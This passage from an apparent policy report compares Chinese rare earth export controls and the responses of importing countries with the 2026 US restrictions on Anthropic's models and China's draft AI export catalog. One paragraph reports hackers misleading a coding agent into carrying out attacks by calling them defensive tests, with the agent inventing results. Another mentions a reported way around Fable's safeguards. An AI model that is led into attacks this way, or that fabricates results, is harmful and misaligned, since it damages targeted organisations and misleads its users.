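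China also restricts exports to individual companies. By late June it had barred 40 Japanese entities, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, from receiving dual-use goods. On July 24 it did the same to 14 European entities, a day after the EU sanctioned 14 Chinese and Hong Kong enterprises over Russia's war in Ukraine, according to ABC News' *China slaps export controls on 14 EU entities for Russia-related sanctions* (2026). The German arms maker Rheinmetall is on the list. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the order also forbids anyone abroad to pass Chinese-made dual-use goods to these companies, so Beijing still applies a narrower version of the controls on trade outside China that it suspended in the October rules.

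### How a license becomes leverage

China rarely needs an outright ban. The licensing system gives officials several ways to apply pressure:

1. **Delay.** The Chinese exporter, not the foreign buyer, applies to the Ministry of Commerce, which has 45 working days to decide. Nine weeks is a long time for a factory that keeps only a few weeks of magnets in stock.
2. **Questions about end use.** The application has to state who will use the goods and for what. In 2025, foreign companies complained that officials also wanted production details and confidential customer information. Whatever the purpose, the answers would help Beijing see where a shortage would hurt most.
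3. **Selective approval.** Officials can approve one customer's order and leave another's waiting. China's magnet exports hit record levels in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, even though sales to the United States and Japan were constrained. In July, exports to Japan halved while the worldwide total fell only 3.6 percent.
4. **Relief in installments.** Beijing can loosen the flow in return for something and keep the option of tightening it again. The two extensions of November 2026 lasted two months each, so Washington has to negotiate with the January deadlines in view.

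Officials can also change the flow of exports without changing any rule. Magnet shipments to the United States were 20 percent lower in August 2026 than in July, and the drop was expected to come up at a Trump–Xi summit in Washington the following month, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). A fall in orders could also explain the drop, and buyers can't easily tell whether officials caused it. This ambiguity helps Beijing because the WTO could rule against a published quota, but a license that doesn't arrive is much harder to challenge. The WTO's Appellate Body has also been unable to hear cases since the end of 2019.

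The pressure also costs China little. Its exports of rare earths, not counting magnets, were worth $82 million in October 2026, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). That was about 0.02 percent of all its exports that month, and 45 percent more than a year earlier. ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026) reported that the tonnage exported over the first ten months fell by 8.7 percent, so higher prices seem to have more than made up for the lost volume.

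All of this works because importers, like users of a model through API access, need new deliveries that officials can approve or hold.

### What weakens a restriction

**Smuggling** becomes more attractive as the price gap widens. At the prices reported in October, a trader who got a kilogram of yttrium out of China could sell it for more than a hundred times its cost. In a 2012 white paper, the Chinese government reported that from 2006 to 2008, foreign customs offices recorded 35 to 59 percent more rare earths arriving from China than Chinese customs recorded leaving. Beijing now polices smuggling harder. In May 2026, the authorities detained two employees of the Japanese Fuji Electric group over an alleged attempt to take rare earth products abroad.

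Rerouting through third countries undercut China's ban on antimony exports to the United States. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so much of this probably came from China. China's rules on foreign-made goods are partly meant to close such routes, but enforcing them means tracing materials through factories that Chinese inspectors can't enter.

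Japan also seems to be finding some yttrium by other routes. It imported 204 tonnes in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). China sold it only 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months, so most of the rest must have come from elsewhere or in another form. Japan's total yttrium imports were still 74 percent lower than a year before.

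**Substitution** works better for some uses than for others. After 2010, oil refiners used less lanthanum in their catalysts and glassmakers used less cerium for polishing. The high prices collapsed partly because these buyers left the market. Mitsubishi Materials now gets about 70 percent of its tungsten from scrap and aims for 100 percent by 2030. Motors that have to run hot are harder to redesign to use less dysprosium and terbium, which may be why China has been strictest with those two metals.

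New supply is the slowest response to a restriction. The price spike of 2011 helped the American company Molycorp finance the reopening of the Mountain Pass mine in California, but prices had fallen by the time its new plant was running, and the company went bankrupt in 2015. High prices attract competitors, but the dominant supplier can ruin them by selling freely again. Investors who know this will hesitate to build a refinery because of a shortage alone, which is one reason governments have created stockpiles and guaranteed prices.

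**Lost trust** lasts longer than any one restriction, and each new restriction gives importers another reason to pay extra for a different supplier. Japan began paying for mines and refineries in other countries after 2010, whether or not there had been an embargo. In 2026, Japan and the other G7 economies pledged to rely on no single country for more than 60 percent of their rare earths by 2030.

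These limits mostly take effect over months or years, while a car plant can run out of magnets in weeks. A restriction is therefore strongest soon after it starts, before buyers have found other sources, and each restriction makes the next a little weaker.

### Which demands have succeeded

There is little evidence that export restrictions secured the trawler captain's release in 2010. Japan let him go about three days after traders first reported trouble, long before any factory could have run short. China was also applying other pressure at the time, including detaining four Japanese nationals and suspending high-level contacts. After the release, China demanded an apology and compensation, which Japan refused even though traders were still reporting delays.

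China's gallium and germanium controls didn't get the United States to relax its chip restrictions, which it tightened in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

The two restrictions of 2025 did better. The United States withdrew several curbs after the April rules and suspended one more after the October rules. But it had adopted those measures only weeks or months earlier, and its main controls on advanced chips stayed in place. The effect of the rare earth restrictions is also hard to separate from that of the tariffs, which were hurting both countries. China got the second concession before the October rules on foreign-made goods had taken effect, because the plant closures in the spring had made the threat credible.

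China hasn't always been able to repeat that success. Fulco reports in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that the September 2026 summit made no headway on the mineral restrictions still disrupting Pentagon and commercial supply chains. The main American technology controls that Beijing objects to also remained in place.

Beijing has made a different demand of Japan. It wants Takaichi to retract a public statement about her country's security, and as of June 2026 she had refused. In October, Japan asked the United States to persuade Beijing to ease the controls. This suggests that the shortage was hurting Japan, but the request was not a concession to Beijing.

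Research on economic sanctions has found a similar pattern. In the best-known collection of cases, Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged about a third of sanctions at least partly successful, and about half of those that sought only a modest change in policy. Critics such as the political scientist Robert Pape think this is too generous, because it credits sanctions with results that military force or other pressure produced. The mineral cases are too few to settle that argument, but they are consistent with modest demands succeeding more often. China has had its clearest successes when it asked a government to undo a recent trade measure, which the American president could do quickly and present as part of a deal. A prime minister who takes back a statement about a possible war cannot present it that way.

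## How importing countries reduced their mineral dependence

Japan's effort to depend less on Chinese rare earths is the oldest of the current programs. Tatsuya Terazawa ran economic policy at the trade ministry when the 2010 dispute began. Davis and Notoya report in *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China* that he admitted to a worried colleague that he knew nothing about rare earths. He then put together a support package of just over $1 billion, which critics told him was far more than he needed.

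### A second supplier for Japan

In 2011, Japan's state agency Jogmec and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million of loans and equity into Lynas, an Australian company that was struggling to pay for a refinery in Malaysia. In return, Japan got a long-term supply of rare earths from outside China. Lynas mines the ore at Mount Weld in Western Australia, ships a concentrate 8,000 kilometers to Malaysia and separates it there into oxides. Sojitz distributes the oxides to magnet makers in Japan, another 5,000 kilometers away. Local opposition and lawsuits held up the refinery for months, and Lynas had to revise its plan for handling radioactive waste several times, but large shipments began in 2012.

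China supplied at least 90 percent of Japan's rare earth imports in 2010 and 60 to 70 percent by 2025. The European supply-risk formula squares each supplier's share, so this drop would roughly halve China's contribution to the score, from at least 0.81 to between 0.36 and 0.49 before the governance weighting. The import figures probably overstate the improvement because they exclude Chinese rare earths that reach Japan inside finished magnets and parts.

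They also combine metals with very different suppliers. Lynas sent Japan only light rare earths until October 2025, when it shipped the first heavy ones, according to Reuters' *Japan’s Sojitz begins importing heavy rare earths from Australia* (2025). A Sojitz representative told the price-reporting agency Argus that an earlier agreement with Lynas would cover about 30 percent of Japan's demand for heavy rare earths. The trade ministry keeps the demand figure secret because "we don't want to let China know that".

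About ten weeks after that first shipment, China cut off Japan's dysprosium and terbium. In March 2026, Lynas agreed to reserve 75 percent of its heavy rare earth oxides for Japan, according to Caixin Global's *After China curbs, Japan secures 75% of Lynas heavy rare earths* (2026). Light rare earths, for which Japan already had a second supplier, kept arriving from China without major disruption. One possible reason is that cutting them off would have hurt Japan less and sent more business to Lynas.

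Sojitz's chief executive says that the cost gap between Lynas and its Chinese rivals is "absolutely unbridgeable", partly because Lynas has to pay for proper waste disposal. So Japan also has to keep Lynas in business. According to *Lynas-Japan deal offers ‘insulation’ from China rare earth pricing*, the joint venture of Jogmec and Sojitz has committed to buying 5,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year, enough for more than 12,000 tonnes of magnets. The venture also guarantees Lynas a minimum price, which the United States Studies Centre's *Australia and Japan identify six high-potential critical minerals projects to collaborate on* recommends considering for other minerals.

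### A guaranteed price for an American mine

A well-run mine outside China can still fail, because its revenue depends on a price that Chinese output largely sets. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) reports that MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, received an average of $51 a kilogram in 2024 for its neodymium-praseodymium oxide, which cost an estimated $50 to $60 a kilogram to produce. This can happen even if Beijing intends no harm. *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, reports that excess Chinese capacity has been enough to push prices down and hurt projects elsewhere.

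Grants don't solve this problem, because they help build a mine but don't raise the price of its output. The US Defense Department gave grant support to Jervois, which owned the country's only primary cobalt mine, and the company suspended operations there when cobalt prices fell.

In July 2025, the department tried something more ambitious at Mountain Pass. The terms, as MP Materials (2025) announced them and Kannan and colleagues explain them, were:

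- For ten years, MP gets at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium. If the market price is lower, the department pays the difference, even on material that MP stockpiles or uses in its own magnets.
- MP builds a second magnet plant, due to start up in 2028. For ten years after that, the department makes sure that military or commercial customers buy everything the plant produces, about 7,000 tonnes a year.
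- The department buys $400 million of preferred shares and receives the right to buy more, which together would give it 15 percent of the company.
- It lends MP $150 million to separate heavy rare earths.
- It takes the first $30 million of any yearly operating earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) above $140 million, and half of anything above $170 million. In a year when MP earned $200 million, the department would get $45 million.

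On the day of the announcement, Argus put the Chinese price at about $63. The next table shows what the guarantee would cost at different market prices once MP reaches its planned output of about 6,500 tonnes a year.

| Market price per kilogram | Department pays per kilogram | Department pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $65 million |
| $63 | $47 | $306 million |
| $40 | $70 | $455 million |

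MP earns $110 in every row, so a fall in the price no longer threatens the mine. The US government takes the loss instead, and can bear it for longer than MP could. A Chinese attempt to ruin MP by selling cheaply would also be expensive for Chinese refiners, who would get less for their much larger output. Chinese magnet makers would benefit from the lower price, though, so the cost to China as a whole would be smaller.

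The mine's early results are good, with record output of 917 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium in the first quarter of 2026, 63 percent more than a year earlier (MP Materials, 2026). The mining and refining business had adjusted earnings of $36.7 million, including $42.3 million from the guarantee, so it would have lost money without the guarantee. In November, the company announced an unexpected adjusted profit (Lazenby, 2026).

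The deal does much less for heavy rare earths. Kannan and colleagues calculate that Mountain Pass could yield less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium a year even after expansion. MP's planned 10,000 tonnes of magnets could need 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths. MP aims to produce 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year, partly from ore it buys, according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). The Center on Global Energy Policy suggests that Washington also finance mines in Brazil to find more ore outside China and Myanmar.

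A guarantee for one company can also discourage its competitors, who have to sell at the market price. MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, doubts that the country loses much as a result. He told investors in 2025 that most of the projects then on offer "simply will not work at virtually any price". He has an interest in dismissing his rivals, but if he is even partly right, a government that offered every company the same terms would pay for many bad mines. The Center on Global Energy Policy doubts that the arrangement would suit markets larger than rare earths, where the same guarantee would cost far more.

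### Reserves

New mines and refineries take years to build, and stockpiles are meant to cover the gap. Officials usually measure a stockpile in days, dividing the amount stored by the country's daily use. A 60-day reserve lasts 60 days if imports stop completely and 120 days if half of them still arrive.

Japan has kept a reserve of rare metals since 1983. It covers 34 metals, with a usual target of 60 days of national consumption and up to 180 days for those whose supply is most at risk. The government doesn't publish how much of each metal it holds, which hides the size of the stocks from China but also left Japanese companies unsure in 2026 whether the country was running out of yttrium.

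The US National Defense Stockpile dates from 1939 and holds metals such as cobalt, tungsten and chromium for the defense industry to use in wartime. Congress authorized the sale of most of it after the Cold War, and by 2021 the rest was worth only $888 million. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that the stockpile would meet less than half of the military's shortfall in a major war. In 2025, Congress provided $2 billion to rebuild it.

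Project Vault, which the Trump administration announced in February 2026, is a planned mineral reserve for civilian manufacturers. It would have about $12 billion in funding, including a loan of up to $10 billion from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export lender. In *What is Project Vault and the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve?*, EXIM promises taxpayers a net profit on the arrangement. The reserve would hold all 60 minerals on the current U.S. critical minerals list, enough for roughly 60 days according to *US launches $12 billion Project Vault critical minerals reserve* from the news aggregator Particle News.

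*Project Vault*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the reserve to an insurance policy. A manufacturer chooses the minerals, grades and quantities it wants the reserve to hold. It pays a commitment fee, and its share of storage and interest costs builds up until it withdraws the material. It can withdraw a set amount each year for normal use if it replaces what it took, which keeps old stock from spoiling. In a shortage, it can draw on the reserve once the market meets conditions agreed in advance.

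VaultCo, the private company that runs the project, signed up the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria in September 2026, and each committed $500 million (Woolcott 2026, *Demand-led Reserves*). *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran 2026) calls the project the country's first commercial reserve of strategic minerals. In October, VaultCo was planning to select a first group of more than ten manufacturers and lend them up to $1 billion to buy minerals, but did not intend to name them at that stage (金融界 2026, *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款*).

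Buying for a reserve can make a shortage worse. American aerospace companies fear that Project Vault, the US mineral reserve, will bid against them for scarce metals, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026), though the bank calls the reserve a "shock absorber". Foreign buyers share this worry. A Frankfurt metals trader, quoted in MiningMX's *US Govt's 'Project Vault' raises market disruption concerns*, described the new competitor as having "almost endlessly deep pockets". Some of the minerals may also have to come from China, so Beijing could slow the filling of a reserve meant to protect the US against it.

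A sixty-day reserve is also small. A Chinese export license can take about nine weeks, so the reserve would supply a factory for roughly the length of one slow application. It would not have covered Japan's dysprosium cutoff, which lasted at least five months.

The form of a stockpiled mineral matters as much as the quantity. Zumwalt-Forbes (2026) argues in *Limiting Adversarial Capital in Critical Minerals Supply Chains* that stockpiles protect much less against a mineral shortage than against a shortage of oil or grain. Western countries have little capacity to turn raw stockpiled material into the high-purity chemicals that factories use. Storing the finished chemicals avoids that problem, but some have a limited shelf life, and buyers may have to retest them before use.

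### Shared targets and shared prices

The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act tries to limit dependence with four benchmarks for 2030. The EU should be able to mine 10 percent, process 40 percent and recycle 25 percent of the strategic materials it uses each year. It should also get no more than 65 percent of any one of them, at any stage of processing, from a single outside country. The benchmarks are goals for the EU as a whole and don't oblige any company to buy from a more expensive supplier. Europe seems far from meeting them for dysprosium, which it hardly recycles and whose supply China still dominates.

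The G7 has pledged to get no more than 60 percent of its rare earths from any one country by 2030. Japan needed about 15 years to reduce its reliance on a single supplier country to 60 to 70 percent, and it started with a refinery already under construction.

At their June 2026 summit in Évian, G7 leaders also set up a critical minerals alliance, with the IEA coordinating much of its work. Its members are to share information about supply chains, rehearse emergencies and run trial stockpiles, beginning with lithium and nickel. Neither metal is on Zumwalt-Forbes's list of minerals that China has put under export controls since 2023. The trial won't relieve the current shortages, though lithium and nickel may be sensible metals for learning how to run a joint stockpile.

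In February 2026, FORGE, a broader group chaired by South Korea, replaced an earlier minerals partnership. Its members include the G7 countries, the EU, Australia and India. *Critical Mineral Policies for Supply Chain Diversification and Price Hedging* explains the American plan, under which members would agree on a reference price for each stage of production and use adjustable tariffs to keep imports from undercutting it. If the reference price of an oxide were $110 and a Chinese shipment arrived at $63, the tariff would be $47. This would protect every producer in the group, whereas the Mountain Pass guarantee protects only one, and manufacturers would pay for it instead of taxpayers.

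The extra cost would be easy to absorb in some products. Zumwalt-Forbes points out that rare earth magnets make up a fraction of a percent of an electric car's cost, so even doubling the price of magnets would barely change the price of the car. Copper is a much larger share of what many manufacturers spend, so a premium on it would be harder to absorb.

A shared tariff works only if customs officers know where a shipment originated. Chinese antimony has probably reached the United States through Thailand and Mexico. Zumwalt-Forbes therefore wants allies to share a list of approved producers, starting with tantalum because auditors already trace it from mine to smelter to keep out metal that finances armed conflict. Approval would have to take into account who controls a producer as well as who formally owns it. In May 2026, Australia's treasurer ordered six foreign shareholders to sell their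 shares in Northern Minerals, which is developing one of the few heavy rare earth deposits outside China. Each holding was small, but the shareholders appeared to be working together to slow the project.

It is too early to judge either group by its results. CRU's *US critical minerals drive Project Vault and a trade bloc push* reports that by early 2026 Washington had signed minerals agreements with 11 countries and finished negotiating with 17 more. One of the more concrete joint projects would recover gallium at an alumina refinery in Western Australia, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expects the Japanese, Australian and American governments to support it with equity.

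### Substitutes and recycling

In *Leapfrogging China's Critical Minerals Dominance*, Crebo-Rediker and Khan (2026) argue that the United States can't win by copying China. They want it to keep building mines and refineries but spend much more on materials that need fewer scarce metals and on recovering metals from waste.

New magnet plants can still leave an importing country dependent on Chinese rare earths. After the June 2025 agreement between Washington and Beijing, China's exports of finished magnets returned to roughly normal levels, but its exports of rare earth metals and compounds stayed below their earlier levels in most months. A magnet factory in Texas that needs Chinese dysprosium can therefore run short of it while the factory's customers are able to buy finished magnets from China.

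One substitute for rare-earth magnets comes from Niron Magnetics, which makes magnets from iron and nitrogen. The US government gave the University of Minnesota $4.25 million for the research in 2011, in response to China's dispute with Japan, and gave the company $17.5 million in 2022. This cost the public far less than the Mountain Pass deal, but Niron didn't begin building its first large factory until September 2025, 14 years after the university's grant. Iron nitride magnets also lose their magnetization more easily than neodymium ones, which is a handicap in a car's drive motor.

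Crebo-Rediker and Khan cite a faster historical precedent. Japan cut off more than 90 percent of America's natural rubber supply in the Second World War, and the US government and industry built up synthetic rubber production within a few years. But chemists had worked out how to make synthetic rubber before the war, so the main problem was scaling up production. Researchers are still looking for an equally good replacement for dysprosium in motors that run hot.

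Recycling can add supply without a new mine. Apple is putting $500 million into MP's Texas plant, partly for a line that recycles magnets. Crebo-Rediker and Khan also want companies to extract metals from mine tailings and coal ash. The United States currently exports electronic waste, some of which may end up in Chinese supply chains.

Recycled magnets can meet a smaller share of demand when demand is growing quickly. If magnets stay in use for 12 years and demand grows by 7 percent a year, the magnets scrapped today equal only 44 percent of what factories need now, and recyclers collect far fewer than all of them.

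### High costs and fading interest

Most of these programs have been slow. Lynas took 14 years after the Japanese investment to ship heavy rare earths, and MP's larger magnet plant won't start up until 2028. From January 1, 2027, American law bars Chinese rare earth magnets from US military equipment, but the Aerospace Industries Association says defense contractors will need waivers because few factories outside China can make the specialized magnets at scale.

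Slow programs are easy to abandon when the shortage ends. The price slump that bankrupted Molycorp, the previous owner of Mountain Pass, also hit Lynas. Lynas survived largely because its Japanese lenders, Jogmec and Sojitz, eased the terms of their loans. They wanted rare earths more than a quick return, and they stayed when an ordinary investor might have left.

Terazawa, who now heads an energy research institute in Tokyo, spent years trying to interest other governments, including the first Trump administration, in cooperating on rare earths. He told Davis and Notoya that the question to ask is "why this didn't happen over the past 15 years".

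Governments probably lose interest in these programs partly because a successful one looks like a waste of money. If a second supplier discourages the dominant one from cutting off supplies, the public sees only the higher price it is paying. The Mountain Pass deal is partly a response to this, because its ten-year contract makes it harder for a later government to withdraw support. If Chinese prices are still low in 2035, though, MP Materials may need another contract.

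### What each tool needs in order to work

Stockpiling demands the most of a product, which first has to store well. A tungsten ingot keeps for decades, but some battery chemicals degrade, and a magnet cut for one motor may not fit the next model. Officials also need to know how fast factories use the product so they can work out how many days a reserve will last. And the product must be the same whoever makes it, so that factories can use what is in the warehouse. In practice, this means meeting a standard specification, which is why Project Vault asks manufacturers to name the grades they need.

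A second supplier is useful mainly because a mineral of a given purity behaves the same wherever it comes from. Japanese magnet makers can buy dysprosium oxide from Lynas in Malaysia instead of from southern China without redesigning their magnets. Long purchase contracts also need steady consumption. Jogmec and Sojitz can promise to buy 5,000 tonnes every year because Japan's carmakers need new magnets every year. AI models differ in this respect, because running a model doesn't use up its weights.

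A price guarantee requires a standard unit and a market price for it. The Defense Department can calculate what it owes MP by subtracting the market price from the guaranteed price because a kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium from California is comparable to a kilogram from China. Officials also need a standard unit to calculate shares for limits such as the EU's 65 percent.

Shared tariffs work best when products are different enough to trace. Customs officers can't easily tell Chinese dysprosium from other dysprosium purified to the same standard, so enforcement depends on audits and paperwork.

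Recycling requires that the valuable material survive use in a form that someone can collect. Dysprosium survives in the magnets of scrapped motors, and a recycler who can remove the magnet has the same metal that a mine would sell.

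## How governments cut off or restrict access to AI models

When the US government restricted Anthropic's AI models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, users had a few hours to find alternatives. A factory with a 60-day mineral reserve would have two months to find another source. Fable 5 is a limited version of Mythos 5. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), Anthropic had released Fable widely that same week but had tightly limited access to Mythos because it feared hackers would misuse the model.

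### The order of June 12

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a license to export either of two models or to give any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone, including American customers the order did not cover. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect a global kill switch. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

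Commerce did not publish the letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*), so its reasons came out gradually. A US official confirmed the next day that the department had sent it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Reuters then obtained a copy. Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, 2026).

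That concern had some basis. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests, then had it carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organizations. Only a few break-in attempts succeeded, and the agent invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work by hand.

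The immediate cause of the order is disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says a tester found a narrow trick that exposed a handful of minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

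The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the danger was as serious as Sacks described. Anthropic and the administration were also already on bad terms. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, argues that officials overstated the added risk and that the ban did nothing about the real risk, that much commercial software has exploitable flaws. But Lutnick may have had evidence that he could not publish. Which side was right matters little to an allied importer, whose users lost access over a dispute between an American company and the American government.

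### What was new in law

Export controls usually cover things that leave the country, such as chips or blueprints. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can immediately impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public notice and comment period that a new regulation normally requires. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

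Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, finds three steps without precedent:

- Commerce treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule had covered only model weights.
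- It treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the opposite view of software that runs on a provider's computers, and companies still rely on those opinions.
- It required a license for every foreign person in the world on the basis of a rule tied to specific countries.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both point out that the bill would hardly be needed if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it went beyond what the law allows.

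A narrower order would not have done what the government wanted. Rozenshtein explains that export law applies most clearly to model weights, which customers with API access never receive. An order covering only the weights would therefore have left customers unaffected and applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce could also have restricted only certain answers, such as working attack code, but then it would have had to trust Anthropic's filters to block them, and the dispute was about whether those filters could be trusted.

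### How access returned

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for some users to have Mythos again (Reddie, 2026). The second letter removed the license requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian engineer at a listed American power company could therefore use Mythos again, but a Canadian power company could not. The letter did not address Fable, which most customers had been using.

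Wider access returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. For the last five of those days, American officials used a list to control who could use Mythos, much as Chinese officials can approve one magnet buyer's license and leave another's pending.

On June 17, during the shutdown, Lutnick and President Trump were at the G7 summit in Évian, where the leaders set up their critical minerals alliance. Companies in some of the countries that Washington wanted in its minerals group had just lost access to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from Britain, conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from users in allied countries. CEPA similarly thinks that the order and its equally abrupt removal gave other countries good reason to doubt the reliability of American suppliers.

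However, Washington wanted Anthropic to change its product and did not use the shutdown to demand anything of an ally. The June 2026 shutdown is strong evidence that the United States can cut off its allies' access to a model, but weaker evidence that it would do so to pressure them, as China has done to Japan with rare earths.

American politicians have mostly criticized how improvised the order was. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objects that the government had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would require frontier AI developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut off their most powerful models. The bill would give Washington more measured options but also make cutoffs easier to carry out. A few days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario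 Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided that outside experts assess them and there are protections against political favoritism.

### Beijing's draft

Chinese officials have also been discussing limits on foreign access since June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the commerce ministry led the closed-door talks. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters reported in July that the companies consulted included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the talks also covered their unreleased models.

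In a speech in Shanghai later that month, President Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but also for security and "controllability". Some observers took his call for openness as settling the matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against that reading. Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security, even when they conflict.

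On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalog of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. Beijing has used the catalog for political purposes before. In August 2020, it added the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses, shortly after Trump ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell its American business. In December 2023, it added technology for making rare earth magnets.

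The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 of the 40 would go on the banned list and 26 on the restricted list. The AI entries fall on both:

- **Banned** technologies include AI-driven tools that generate and mutate malicious code. Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, are also banned, as *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) explains.
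- **Restricted** technologies, which need a license, include AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, and models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. They also include the weights of any model that reaches one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights), or a place among the top ten models in the world.

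A big developer could reach the compute threshold. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips running at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, and a cluster of 10,000 chips in about four months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is well above the size threshold.

The three thresholds differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its weights, but only the developer knows exactly how much computing the training took. The ranking threshold changes whenever a competitor releases something better, so a model can fall below it without changing. This fits the ministry's promise to remove outdated technology from the catalog.

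China's draft revision of its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports does not cover many ways of offering AI models abroad. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a ministry spokesperson says the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. API access, websites, apps and software sold as an online service do not meet that test, even if they run on a restricted model, and neither do light versions that run on a user's own device. Technology already made public through open release or academic papers is also exempt. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count as an export, but the license is automatic if the servers are the Chinese company's own cloud.

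### Would a new open-weight release need a license?

If the ministries adopt the draft as written, the answer depends on the model:

- A model below all three thresholds, and trained on neither core nor important data, would need no license.
- A restricted model would need one even if the developer planned to give it away. But the ministry promises automatic licenses for open releases, granted more or less as soon as the developer files.
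- A model in a banned category could not legally go abroad at all, open or closed.

It is unclear how the draft would apply to a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking. The draft bans technology for generating malicious code, and strong coding models can do some of that even if nobody built them for it. If officials read the entry broadly, they could block an open release that a developer considers an ordinary upgrade. The ministry stresses that the scope is narrow, and it would probably not want to ban China's best coding models, but it will decide what the entry covers.

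Exporters already have to register listed technologies on a ministry website before sending them abroad. This requirement began on October 16 and continues until the final catalog takes effect, according to the ministry's published answers to reporters. Within a week, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could continue open releases and overseas licensing. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions about the announcement. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI"出海"信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones. Z.ai made the weights of its GLM-5.3 model available for download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

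The public comment period ended on November 15. The ministries don't appear to have published a final catalog by early December, so only registration is in force.

Chinese open models have kept coming so far, and some Chinese businesses even welcome the draft. The founder of one AI startup told reporters that small exporters had held back from foreign business because they had to guess where the limits were. But exporters would still need a license, even if it is automatic, and slow approvals were enough to choke China's magnet exports in 2025. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can.

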